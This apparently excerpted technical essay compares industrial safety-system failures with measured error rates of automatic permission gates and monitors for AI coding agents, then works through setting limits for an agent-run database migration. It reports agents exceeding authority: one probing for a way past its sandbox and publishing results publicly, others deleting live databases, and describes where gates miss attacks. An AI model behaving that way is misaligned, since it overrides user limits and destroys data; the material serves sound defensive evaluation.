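| Milford Haven | Too many alarms, most with high priority; slower emptying of the flare drum | No available safety assessment of the change to the drum | Stuck valve, corroded pipe, decision to keep running |
| Grangemouth | Staff disconnected one trip and bypassed another | A note on a wiring plan and a memo that nobody followed up | Misread level, undersized relief valve, waxy instruments |
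| Guam | FAA staff confined the warning to a distant ring | Software settings and an evaluation, but no written agreement | Captain's descent, poor monitoring, fatigue, training |
| Tempe | Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking | Part of the software's design | Distracted operator, unstable classification, disabled Volvo braking |

At Grangemouth, on Guam and in Tempe, people deliberately loosened a protection, certainly to reduce false alarms on Guam and in Tempe, and possibly for the same reason at Grangemouth. No one made a comparable decision at Milford Haven. Each alarm there may have seemed reasonable to whoever added it, but the tolerance of the whole system loosened because the operators could no longer respond to all of them.

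Some of the people involved knew about the changes, so better records alone would not have solved the problem. The operators at Grangemouth and their supervisors knew the trip was dead, and an FAA evaluation had noted the inhibited warning two years before the crash. But no step forced anyone to reconsider the change by a certain date. Under current alarm and safety standards for shelving and bypass, the change marked "temporary" on the Grangemouth wiring plan would have needed a time limit and a substitute protection.

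Such rules would have helped less in Tempe, because the suppression was a permanent feature working as designed. Before any test drive, Uber could usefully have estimated in how many plausible emergencies the software would recognise the danger with less than about a second to spare. A delay designed to filter out false alarms is safe only when the software recognises danger early, and this system's recognition was often unstable.

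Each weakened protection also had others behind it. People seem to have counted on these, but they did not check their state before weakening the first. The Uber car had an operator in the seat. The Guam flight had a controller, a crew and a warning device in the cockpit. At Grangemouth, the contractor sized the relief valves assuming the trip would work, while the operators who worked without the trip had their gauges.

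### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators explain how a particular chain of events happened, often in more detail than any experiment or log. They cannot easily measure how much a bypass or a loose limit raises the risk, because they study a biased sample. It leaves out trips that prevented a disaster, as well as needless trips, which cause lost production and perhaps a log entry.

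Suppose 1,000 plants each face one real emergency in ten years, and 100 of them have bypassed their trip. Those 100 plants have 100 accidents. The trips at the other 900 fail once in a hundred emergencies, so those plants have 9 accidents. Investigators who study all 109 accidents will find a bypass in 92 percent of them. In this example, bypassing multiplied the risk of an accident by 100. But investigators would find the same 92 percent if 92 percent of all plants had bypassed their trips and bypassing made no difference to safety. To distinguish the two cases, they have to count the bypasses at plants that had no accident.

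The same bias hides the benefits of a looser tolerance. The one-second wait looks like a mistake if the Tempe crash is the only evidence. To judge it fairly, an engineer would also need to know how often the software would have braked unnecessarily without it, and how many of those stops would have caused a following driver to crash. A shorter wait, or partial braking during the wait, might well have been better than either a full second without braking or no wait at all, but one collision isn't enough evidence to tell which option was best.

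Hindsight similarly affects how people judge missed alarms. An investigator at Milford Haven knows which few of the 275 alarms mattered and can trace how the operators missed them, but the operators had to find those alarms without knowing that there would be an explosion. Accidents also tend to lead to recommendations for the warnings that would have prevented them. If a plant adds an alarm after each incident and never removes any, it moves towards having too many for operators to pick out the important ones, as happened at Milford Haven.

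The facts of an accident can be uncertain. At Grangemouth, a supervisor who entered the control room after the explosion found the valve's controller fully open, but HSE's inspectors later found it fully shut. Two operators admitted several months later that they had altered the controls, and some of their accounts never matched the physical evidence. The chart recorders were not synchronised, and several of the recorders' pens had stopped working. HSE had to reconstruct the sequence from fragments of the vessel and calculations of flow. The data from the Uber car show much more precisely what the software did, but they can't show what its designers would have decided with a better risk assessment.

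Later summaries can also soften the findings. The NTSB blamed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system at Guam and its failure to manage that system. *Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's page about the accident, lists inhibition "due to reliability concerns" as the contributing factor and omits the management failure from its statement of the cause. The FAA's wording is accurate about the motive, but someone who read only that page would learn less about who was responsible.

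Accident investigations are more useful as evidence about risk when they lead to inspections of sites that had no accident. After the Guam crash, the FAA rechecked the altitude warning at all 193 of its sites that had one and found that nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar at Fayetteville, North Carolina. The agency also flight-tested the warning at 23 sites and discovered an area at Florence, South Carolina, where the system was inhibited without anyone knowing. According to the NTSB exhibit, inspections of new radars had not been required to include the warning until then.

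## Measured error rates of automatic checks on AI agents

Testing a gate on an AI agent is much easier than finding a disabled altitude warning, for which the FAA needed inspections and test flights. The tester runs the gate on actions that people have already sorted into harmless and dangerous, then counts the mistakes. Anthropic, OpenAI and several university groups published tests of this kind in 2026. The share of dangerous actions that a gate missed ranged from less than 1 percent to 81 percent, largely because the tests used different kinds of action.

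### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's gate is part of auto mode, which is now the usual starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Auto mode sorts each action by type before it runs. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier, which is a language model separate from the agent.

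The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. Actions that pass the filter run. If the filter flags an action, the model rereads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules on what to block, followed by exceptions and guidance on how to judge what the user authorised.

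Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification can't affect the decision, and it removes the output of earlier commands because that may contain hostile text. The classifier therefore can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

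### The errors of each stage

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together. An action is overeager when an agent that is trying to help goes dangerously beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
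| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The slower review clears about 95 percent of the harmless actions that the filter flags and about one in nine of the flagged overeager actions. An action is blocked only if both stages flag it, so the arrangement resembles 2 out of 2 voting in a shutdown system. Both reduce needless halts but increase misses.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would miss about 7 of them and block about 8,500 harmless actions. With the review, the gate would miss 17 and block about 400 harmless actions. The review prevents roughly 780 needless blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. If missing a dangerous action does more harm than 780 needless blocks, the filter alone would be the better gate by this arithmetic.

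The miss rates are much less certain than the rate of needless blocks. If 17 percent means 9 misses in 52, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. The filter's 6.6 percent doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52 (three would be 5.8 percent and four 7.7), so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Anthropic also tuned the filter on these same overeager actions, so its miss rate on new ones could be higher.

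Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those could well be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not given it permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

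These figures describe the gate in March, when its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's August announcement includes new tests of dangerous actions but no new rate of needless blocks.

### From one action to a whole run

A developer who leaves an agent working overnight cares about the whole run. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a run of n harmless actions is

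1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ.

The last column of the table assumes that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that the gate misses 17 percent of those.

| Actions in the run | Average number of false blocks | Chance of at least one false block | Chance that a dangerous action gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% | 1.7% |
| 250 | 1 | 63% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% | 16% |

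With the uncertainty in the miss rate, the 4.2 percent for a 250-action run could be anything from about 2 to 7 percent.

False blocks probably aren't independent. If the classifier doesn't recognise a company's own server as trusted, it may block every upload to that server and nothing else. The average number of blocks per run would stay the same, but fewer runs would contain a block, and those that did would contain several. If blocks came in groups of four, for instance, only about 22 percent of 250-action runs would contain one.

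It is also unclear which actions to count in n. Anthropic describes its 10,000 harmless actions as real tool calls by employees' agents, but does not say whether they include calls that pass without review. If they include only reviewed actions, n should too, and a run with 250 reviewed actions could contain many more actions in total.

As calculated earlier, about one block in six is justified when one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The share would be about two in three if one action in 100 were dangerous, and one in fifty if only one in 10,000 were. The miss rate has much less effect. With one dangerous action in 1,000, any miss rate between 9 and 30 percent would leave roughly 15 to 19 percent of blocks justified. A user who judges the gate by how often its blocks seem sensible would therefore learn almost nothing about how many dangerous actions it misses.

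### Blocking one action and continuing

If every false block ended the run, about 63 percent of harmless 250-action runs would fail. Auto mode avoids this by stopping only the blocked action. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the decision. A false block then usually requires one retry.

The retries end after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An automated job with nobody to ask then stops. Other sessions return to manual approval, so the most doubtful sessions get the kind of review that caught few dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

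With the fast filter alone, a run of 250 harmless actions would average 21 false blocks. Nearly two thirds of such runs would reach the limit of twenty blocks, so the consequences would go beyond a retry. This is a reason to use the slower review, but the figure of 780 needless blocks does not reflect it.

With both stages, if errors were independent, only about one 250-action run in 60,000 would have three false blocks in a row. But an agent's second attempt tends to resemble its first. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all retries after a false block are also falsely blocked, while the average stays at one false block per run. About 13 percent of runs would then stop for a person. Assuming independent errors can therefore make the estimate wrong by a factor of thousands, as it can for sensors that share a cause of failure.

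Retries also carry a safety risk. If an agent kept trying the same dangerous action and the gate had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one of the first three attempts got through would be 43 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and the agent often switches to something safer. Still, the limit of three has to balance wasted runs against this risk.

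OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports what the company's coding agent, Codex, does after an automatic reviewer blocks an action. Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. The reviewer, a second agent, checks only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative count of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

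At those rates, a run of 250 actions without the reviewer would need about 18 approvals from a person. With the reviewer, about one such run in 14 would stop for the user.

OpenAI's reviewer refuses about 1 percent of the actions it reviews, which is 0.07 percent of all actions. The first figure is higher than Anthropic's 0.4 percent and the second is lower, so the result of a comparison depends on which one is used. Neither is strictly a false block rate, since some of the refusals may have been right. Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9 percent were false blocks only if the users were right to approve them.

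OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7 percent of artificial examples of overeager behaviour. It missed 0.7 percent of simulated attacks that tried to steal secrets, upload data or run outside code, but 9.8 percent when the set also included deletions and data tampering. The researchers often judged that the attacks it let through were not serious enough to block, so some of those misses may reflect a disagreement about where to set the limit.

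### Requests with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode's permission gate on deliberately ambiguous requests. The user's aim was clear, but the request left open which items it covered, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The 128 prompts involved four kinds of maintenance work, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the gate missed 81 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95 percent confidence interval, 74 to 87 percent).

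besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary summary, gives the counts behind that figure. The counts yield the same percentages that Ji and colleagues report, and the two sources together are enough to fill in this table.

| | Dangerous actions | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 27 (29.7%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
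| Outside the classifier's scope | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 27 (19.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Overall, the gate blocked harmless actions about as often as dangerous ones. A block on these requests gave almost no information about whether the user had authorised the action.

The classifier seems to have made these errors because it responded to how dangerous an action looked. According to besthub.dev, the miss rate fell from 94 to 78 percent as actions affected more items, and the false block rate rose from 9 to 35 percent when the surroundings were riskier. This fits Anthropic's finding that its classifier usually identifies the danger and makes its mistakes in judging whether the action was permitted.

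The other large source of misses was the types of action that auto mode allows without review. These made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were dangerous, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36 percent of the dangerous actions in this test. Lowering that figure would mean reviewing more types of action, which would also add false blocks and delay to ordinary work.

Ji and colleagues don't think their 81 percent contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because the workloads differ so much. More than half of the actions in their test were dangerous, and every request was ambiguous. Anthropic's false block rate came from ordinary work by its own employees, who may be better than most people at giving an agent clear instructions. Ambiguous requests also make the labels harder to defend. According to besthub.dev, a language model assigned the labels and people checked them.

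A company's miss rate could fall anywhere between the two results. If half of its agents' dangerous actions followed from ambiguous requests, and the two miss rates applied to their respective halves, the gate would miss 49 percent. The company could estimate its own rate by labelling a sample of its agents' actions, but the sample would have to be large to include enough dangerous ones.

### Judging a command by its effects

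A classifier that reads only the text of a command can't always predict what the command will do. For example, "make clean" runs a project's own cleanup instructions, which might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a gate called Caper that checks a command's effects. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network off, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

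The comparison of gates used two sets of tasks. The 682 tasks in SABER are legitimate requests that cause harm if carried out carelessly. In the other set's 102 tasks, an innocent-looking command runs a harmful tool. Each of these 102 tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Gate | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
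|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own system | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode removed only about a quarter of the harm on SABER and an eighth on the hidden-harm tasks. The researchers ran its rules and two-stage design with a different company's model as the classifier and an agent that wasn't Claude, so these results don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. Caper used the same classifier model, which makes the comparison a fairer test of the two designs than of the two products.

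The false block figures amount to four, two and one of the 102 twins, so the differences between them could easily be chance. The difference in hidden harm, 64 tasks against 7 inside Claude Code, is unlikely to be chance, but the researchers built those tasks themselves to contain the kind of harm that Caper can observe.

The most useful result comes from varying the information given to the approving model. Without the report of effects, it allowed harm in 17.6 percent of the hidden-harm tasks and blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins. With the report, those rates fell to 7.8 and 1.0 percent. When a model predicted the effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but the gate still blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins. Observing the effects worked like using a less noisy gauge in the alarm calculations, which lowers both error rates at the same limit.

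Caper can undo only what happens inside the workspace. Nothing can recall a sent email or a payment, so a gate has to approve or block these actions before they happen, using the text and whatever else it can look up.

### Whether a gate honours permission

Some operations are dangerous only when nobody has authorised them. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* with 50 scenarios. Each scenario describes one operation, such as a refund, in four situations, and the person asking has valid permission in only two of them. A gate that always blocks or always allows therefore gets exactly half of the situations right.

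Many blocks in these tests resulted from unusable answers rather than decisions. When the researchers asked a small language model for a detailed review in a set format, it failed to give a usable answer on about 120 of 160 requests, and the system blocked each of those operations because it had no approval. In one run, this gate let no forbidden operation through but completed only 10 of 80 authorised ones. After the researchers forced the model to use the required format, the gate completed 71 of the 80 and still let nothing forbidden through in that run.

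Claude Code treats a missing answer the same way, denying an action if the server returns no verdict on it, according to Anthropic's documentation. This is the safer default, but it also produces spurious trips, as does a shutdown valve that closes when its air supply fails. A company that counts blocks as evidence of protection should first separate out those caused by a failed review.

Jing and colleagues also tested whether a second reviewer helps. They took 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control policies, and software had already worked out the right answer for each request. An operation went ahead only if every reviewer approved it. Qwen3.5 is a general language model in two sizes, and Safeguard is an OpenAI model for checking content against a policy.

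| Reviewers | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Authorised requests not approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3.5 | 261 | 111 |
| Large Qwen3.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 179 |
| Small Qwen3.5 and large Qwen3.5 | 1 | 119 |
| Large Qwen3.5 and Safeguard | 0 | 181 |

Any reviewer can stop an operation, so the arrangement corresponds to 1-out-of-2 voting. Adding the large model to the small one removed 260 wrong approvals and 8 rightful ones. Adding Safeguard to the large model removed one wrong approval and 171 rightful ones. The safety gain from adding Safeguard was too small to distinguish from chance, while the share of authorised requests refused rose from 1.3 to 23.6 percent.

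Rule-based checks have trouble with permission for a different reason. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines 22 runs in which a rule-based check raised a false alarm. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in ordinary prose, but the check's list of approved recipients didn't take that into account. Another false alarm came from a limit on identical requests, meant to catch agents stuck in a loop. An agent triggered it by rereading a list of labels while adding new ones.

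Researchers don't always agree on whether an agent has exceeded its authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), people and an automated judge agreed on 97 percent of a sample of cases. The three experts who labelled the scenarios for Jing and colleagues were unanimous on 93 percent. A test can't measure error rates of 1 or 2 percent with much confidence when its labels are in doubt that often.

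### Attacks and real sessions

As part of Anthropic's August tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic about some of those that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic reports that, among attacks the company had never seen, the classifier then caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

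More information may have reduced both kinds of error, as it did for Caper. But Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless actions the revised classifier blocked, so some of the improvement may have come from making the classifier stricter.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. This is weak evidence of the gate's effect, because the success rate averaged only 0.09 percent with permission checks off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero could be chance. The effect of a gate is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the test and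 published the results, and OpenAI released a newer reviewer shortly before publication.

The earlier comparison of flagged sessions measured harm rather than blocks, and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of sessions under manual approval and 2.4 percent in auto mode. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

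Besides the selection problems described earlier, Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate a margin of error. The grading also depends on a model's judgment of what the user had asked for. If the model misjudged this in a few percent of sessions, the errors could account for much of the 2.4 percent, though they would affect the gap less if they were similar in both groups. The result is compatible with auto mode preventing harm, but the tester experiment is better evidence because the gate and the people judged the same commands.

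### Watching a whole sequence of actions

All these gates judge one action at a time, even when they can see earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this may not be enough for an agent that works for hours or days. During limited internal use, a model told to post its results only to Slack spent about an hour looking for a way past the sandbox, then also published the results on a public website. In another case, the model took a series of steps that might each have looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

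OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If it finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the record and let the work continue if the alarm was false. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row is a much simpler check that also responds to a pattern across several actions.

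A false alarm from this monitor is more disruptive than a retry. If it pauses an eight-hour overnight run after one hour while the user is asleep, the agent loses seven hours of working time. The monitor must therefore raise fewer false alarms per run than a gate that blocks single actions. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often without weakening the protection.

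To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. That command would be rated harmless based on its outcome, but might not be if the rating considered what the agent attempted.

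The test also used the incidents that had led OpenAI to build the safeguards, so it doesn't show how they would perform on a new kind of misbehaviour. The model did not always repeat its original actions in the reruns, which makes before-and-after counts harder to interpret. OpenAI gives neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate for the monitor. To compare the monitor with a gate, a developer would need both rates, counted per session, and how long each paused session waited for a person.

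## Setting tolerances for an AI plan

To set a tolerance for an agent, a company needs to know its gate's error rates, as well as what harm each departure could do, how quickly, and whether anyone could reverse it. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to move 40,000 customer records to a new database overnight. The agent proposes a plan, and an engineer approves it.

Under the plan, the agent copies the records in 80 batches of 500 and compares each batch with the original. It then switches the shop's website to the new database and deletes three temporary tables it made during the job. The old database stays unchanged for 30 days. The job starts at 1 a.m. and normally takes two hours and about 400 actions. It costs $60 and involves only the two databases. All the company's figures are invented.

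### Five limits and their responses

| Limit | Harm it guards against | Reversible? | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records changed | Wrong or missing details in the new database | Yes, until the website switches over | Up to two hours |
| Deletions | Permanent loss of customer data | Only with a separate backup | Seconds at most |
| Spending | An unexpected bill | No, but it usually grows gradually | Minutes |
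| Running time | A shop that isn't working when customers arrive at 6 a.m. | No, but the delay is visible early | Hours |
| Outside systems contacted | Customer data reaching a stranger | No | Seconds at most |

The company can respond to a departure in four ways: log it without interrupting the job, block one action and let the agent try another way, pause the job until a person decides, or stop the job automatically in a safe state.

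| Limit | Tolerance | Delay | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records changed | Five mismatches in a batch; none in the old database | Three batches in a row | Log each mismatch, then pause | Analogy with process alarms |
| Deletions | The three temporary tables only | None | Block before execution; pause if the agent tries again | Measured in tests of coding agents |
| Spending | $90 | None | Pause | Analogy with the fuel tank |
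| Running time | Until 4:30 a.m. | 30 minutes for a person to answer | Pause, then stop at 5 a.m. | Analogy with the fuel tank |
| Outside systems contacted | The two databases only | None | Block before connection; pause if the agent tries again | Partly measured in the same tests |

The measurements support the method of checking first. They don't supply the numbers, which each company has to work out for itself.

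An on-delay suits the mismatched records because copying is slow and reversible. Three batches take four and a half minutes, and at worst the agent has to copy 1,500 records again. An on-delay does not suit changes to the old database, because the plan only reads from it and any change is a departure.

The company sets the spending limit by working backwards from the harm, as with the fuel tank. It refuses to pay more than $120. Its cost reports arrive ten minutes late, stopping the job takes another five, and the agent's account can spend at most $2 a minute. The agent could therefore spend up to $30 more before the job stops, so the limit is $90. A single purchase, such as a year's server rental, could exceed that limit, so it needs a check before it goes through.

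The job can run until 5 a.m. at the latest, because reversing an unfinished job takes up to an hour and has to be done by 6. Past jobs of this kind took 120 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If the times follow a bell curve, a limit at 3:35 a.m. would catch the slowest 1 percent. But nobody needs to act at 3:35, so the company only logs that the job has run past that time.

The limits also affect each other. At $30 an hour, a slow but harmless job reaches the $90 spending limit and pauses at 4 a.m., half an hour before the time limit. The engineer should notice this when approving the plan.

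### Checking deletions before they happen

In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the live database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, by the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials, which it tried to fix with an access token that had much wider powers than its intended use required. The newest surviving backup was months old. The founder wrote that there was "no confirmation step" in a post quoted by Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026).

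These details come mainly from the founder, who was in dispute with his suppliers, but Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports a similar accident in which another agent mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

An on-delay could not have prevented the PocketOS loss, because a single deletion left nothing to protect. Even when items are deleted one by one, there may be little more time to respond. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation about Claude Code. At that speed, 40,000 records would be gone in 86 seconds. A three-second on-delay would lose about 1,400 of them, and an engineer who took five minutes to respond would be too late to save any. Holding the command until somebody confirms it would delay the work but lose no records.

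Wu and colleagues measured what happens when an agent has to undo its own damage. They tested YoloFS, among other systems. It is a file system that shows an agent what its last command changed and lets it reverse the changes. On the 102 hidden-harm tasks, the agent reversed changes in 66 runs, about 3 of which ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. Caper, which checks a command's effects before keeping them, reduced the total number of harmful runs from 36 to 8.

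One of their cases resembles the customer migration. A user asked the agent to migrate a database with the command "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. Auto mode, running with another company's model, allowed it. Caper blocked it because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration part of the command.

Caper can't reverse changes to a live database on another server, so the company would have to rehearse the deletions on a copy. The rehearsal isn't conclusive, because a tool may behave differently the next time it runs. At Caper's typical 3.7 seconds per command, the check would add only about 11 seconds for three deletions, or 25 minutes for all 400 actions.

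Keeping the old database for 30 days removes much of the remaining danger, because data mistakenly deleted from the new one can be copied back from the old. This works only if the agent's credentials can't delete the old database or its backups. A written instruction is weaker protection. The PocketOS agent had been told not to run destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

### Matching the response to the risk

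Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues provide a way to compare responses by cost. Let P be the chance that a departure will cause harm and C the cost of that harm. Let I be the cost of intervening, K the extra cost if the intervention was needless, and e the share of the harm that it prevents. Their cost model implies that intervening is cheaper than doing nothing when

P > (I + K) / (eC + K).

The same comparison works for choosing between two responses. In the next table, I includes every cost of a halt, and K is zero. A block prevents only half the harm because the agent may find another way to cause it.

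| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Cheapest from this chance of a $5,000 loss | Cheapest from this chance of a $500,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Block and retry | $1 | 50% | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| Pause for a person | $50 | 90% | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| Stop in a safe state | $400 | 99% | 78% | 0.8% |

If a damaged batch costs $5,000 to repair, a 1 percent chance of damage justifies a block but not a pause. A 1 percent chance of losing the customer database, if that would cost $500,000, justifies stopping the job.

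No gate can reliably distinguish a 0.02 percent chance of harm from a 0.03 percent chance, so for deletions and outside systems, the company does better with a fixed list of what the agent may do.

Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested a choice between two interventions on business records. One cost 20 percent more to carry out than the other, but half as much in compensation when it was needless. Using both beat using the better one alone only when their false-alarm costs differed greatly. In the migration, a needless stop costs 400 times as much as a needless retry, so graded responses look worthwhile, but this is an analogy from the business records.

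The method also learns its thresholds from tens of thousands of past cases, but a company may move its customer database only once in several years. Even with that much data, adding thresholds sometimes raised costs on new cases because the system had fitted chance patterns in the old ones. This is a reason to start with five limits instead of fifty.

### A budget for needless halts

Suppose the company accepts a needless pause or stop in one job out of 20. That figure is a guess by analogy with the alarm targets for plants, and the company should revise it if engineers start switching checks off.

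With five limits, each can needlessly halt about 1 percent of jobs without exceeding the budget. If the company later has 25 limits at the same rate, and their errors are independent, 22 percent of jobs will halt needlessly. To stay within the budget, each limit could needlessly halt only about one job in 500. A team that proposes a new limit should therefore have to justify it, as in a rationalisation.

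The gate needs particular care because it runs so often. At the 0.4 percent false block rate Anthropic measured, a job of 400 actions has 1.6 false blocks on average, and about 80 percent of such jobs have at least one. If every block paused the job, the gate alone would use 16 times the whole budget. Keeping those pauses to 1 percent of jobs would require a false block rate of about one in 40,000. To show such a rate with 95 percent confidence, the company would need about 120,000 harmless actions without a false block.

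Having the gate review fewer actions is an easier way to meet the budget. The engineer approves the exact copying script along with the plan, and software checks that nobody has changed the script. If only 20 actions then need review, they produce 0.08 false blocks per job. If the gate also blocks one retry in ten, about 0.8 percent of jobs will pause needlessly.

The company then has to count the halts. Three in the first 20 jobs would be weak evidence that the true rate is above 5 percent, since a 5 percent rate would produce at least three about 8 percent of the time. Ten in 100 jobs would be a good reason to review the limits, because a 5 percent rate would produce at least ten only about 3 percent of the time. Reviewers should first look for false readings and missing exceptions. They shouldn't meet the budget by letting more deletions through.

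### Check-ins that adapt to the user

Fixed limits suit deletions, but engineers may want different amounts of supervision for ordinary work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared check-ins during a task with a single confirmation at the end. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) report in *Hedwig* that 81 percent of the 48 participants preferred check-ins during the task. They also surveyed 21 experienced software engineers, 11 of whom wanted check-ins at key milestones.

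Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask for approval. Software outside the language model first enforces hard rules, such as never writing to a certain folder. It then scores each remaining action on 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the user has refused similar ones. In the demonstration, actions with a score above 0.90 ran silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a list for later review, and those below 0.20 needed the user's approval. Each of the user's answers adjusts the scoring, and the user can withdraw trust from one kind of work without resetting the rest.

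Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 file changes. An AI judge decided that a cautious developer would want to approve four of them. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer who wanted no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. The results illustrate the trade-off but can't establish which system is better, because the developers were invented, each test ran once, and only Hedwig had practised on their past decisions.

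Hedwig also treats an approval rate of at least 90 percent as a preference for fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve more than 90 percent of permission prompts, so a typical user would reach that rate whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig also doesn't yet account for whether a change can be undone. The company could let past approvals reduce check-ins on copying and formatting, but they should never loosen the limits on deletions or outside systems.

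### Who may change a limit

The agent should have no means of changing its own limits. For people, the company could use rules like these.

| Change | Who approves it | How long it lasts | Protection in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% more money or time | Engineer on duty | This job | The 5 a.m. stop stays in place |
| More mismatched records | Owner of the customer data | This job | Somebody inspects a sample of the mismatches |
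| Deletion of another table | Data owner and a second engineer | One command, within an hour | A backup that somebody has successfully restored |
| Contact with another system | Data owner and security team | This job | Access to one address and only the necessary fields |
| Gate switched off | Data owner and security team | One hour | The agent works only on a copy |

Each entry in the record should give the old and new limits, the reason for the change, who approved it, when it expires and what the agent did while the new limit applied. The old limit should return automatically at the expiry time. For the last row, having a person approve each command would be a poor substitute, because Anthropic's testers blocked few of the dangerous commands.

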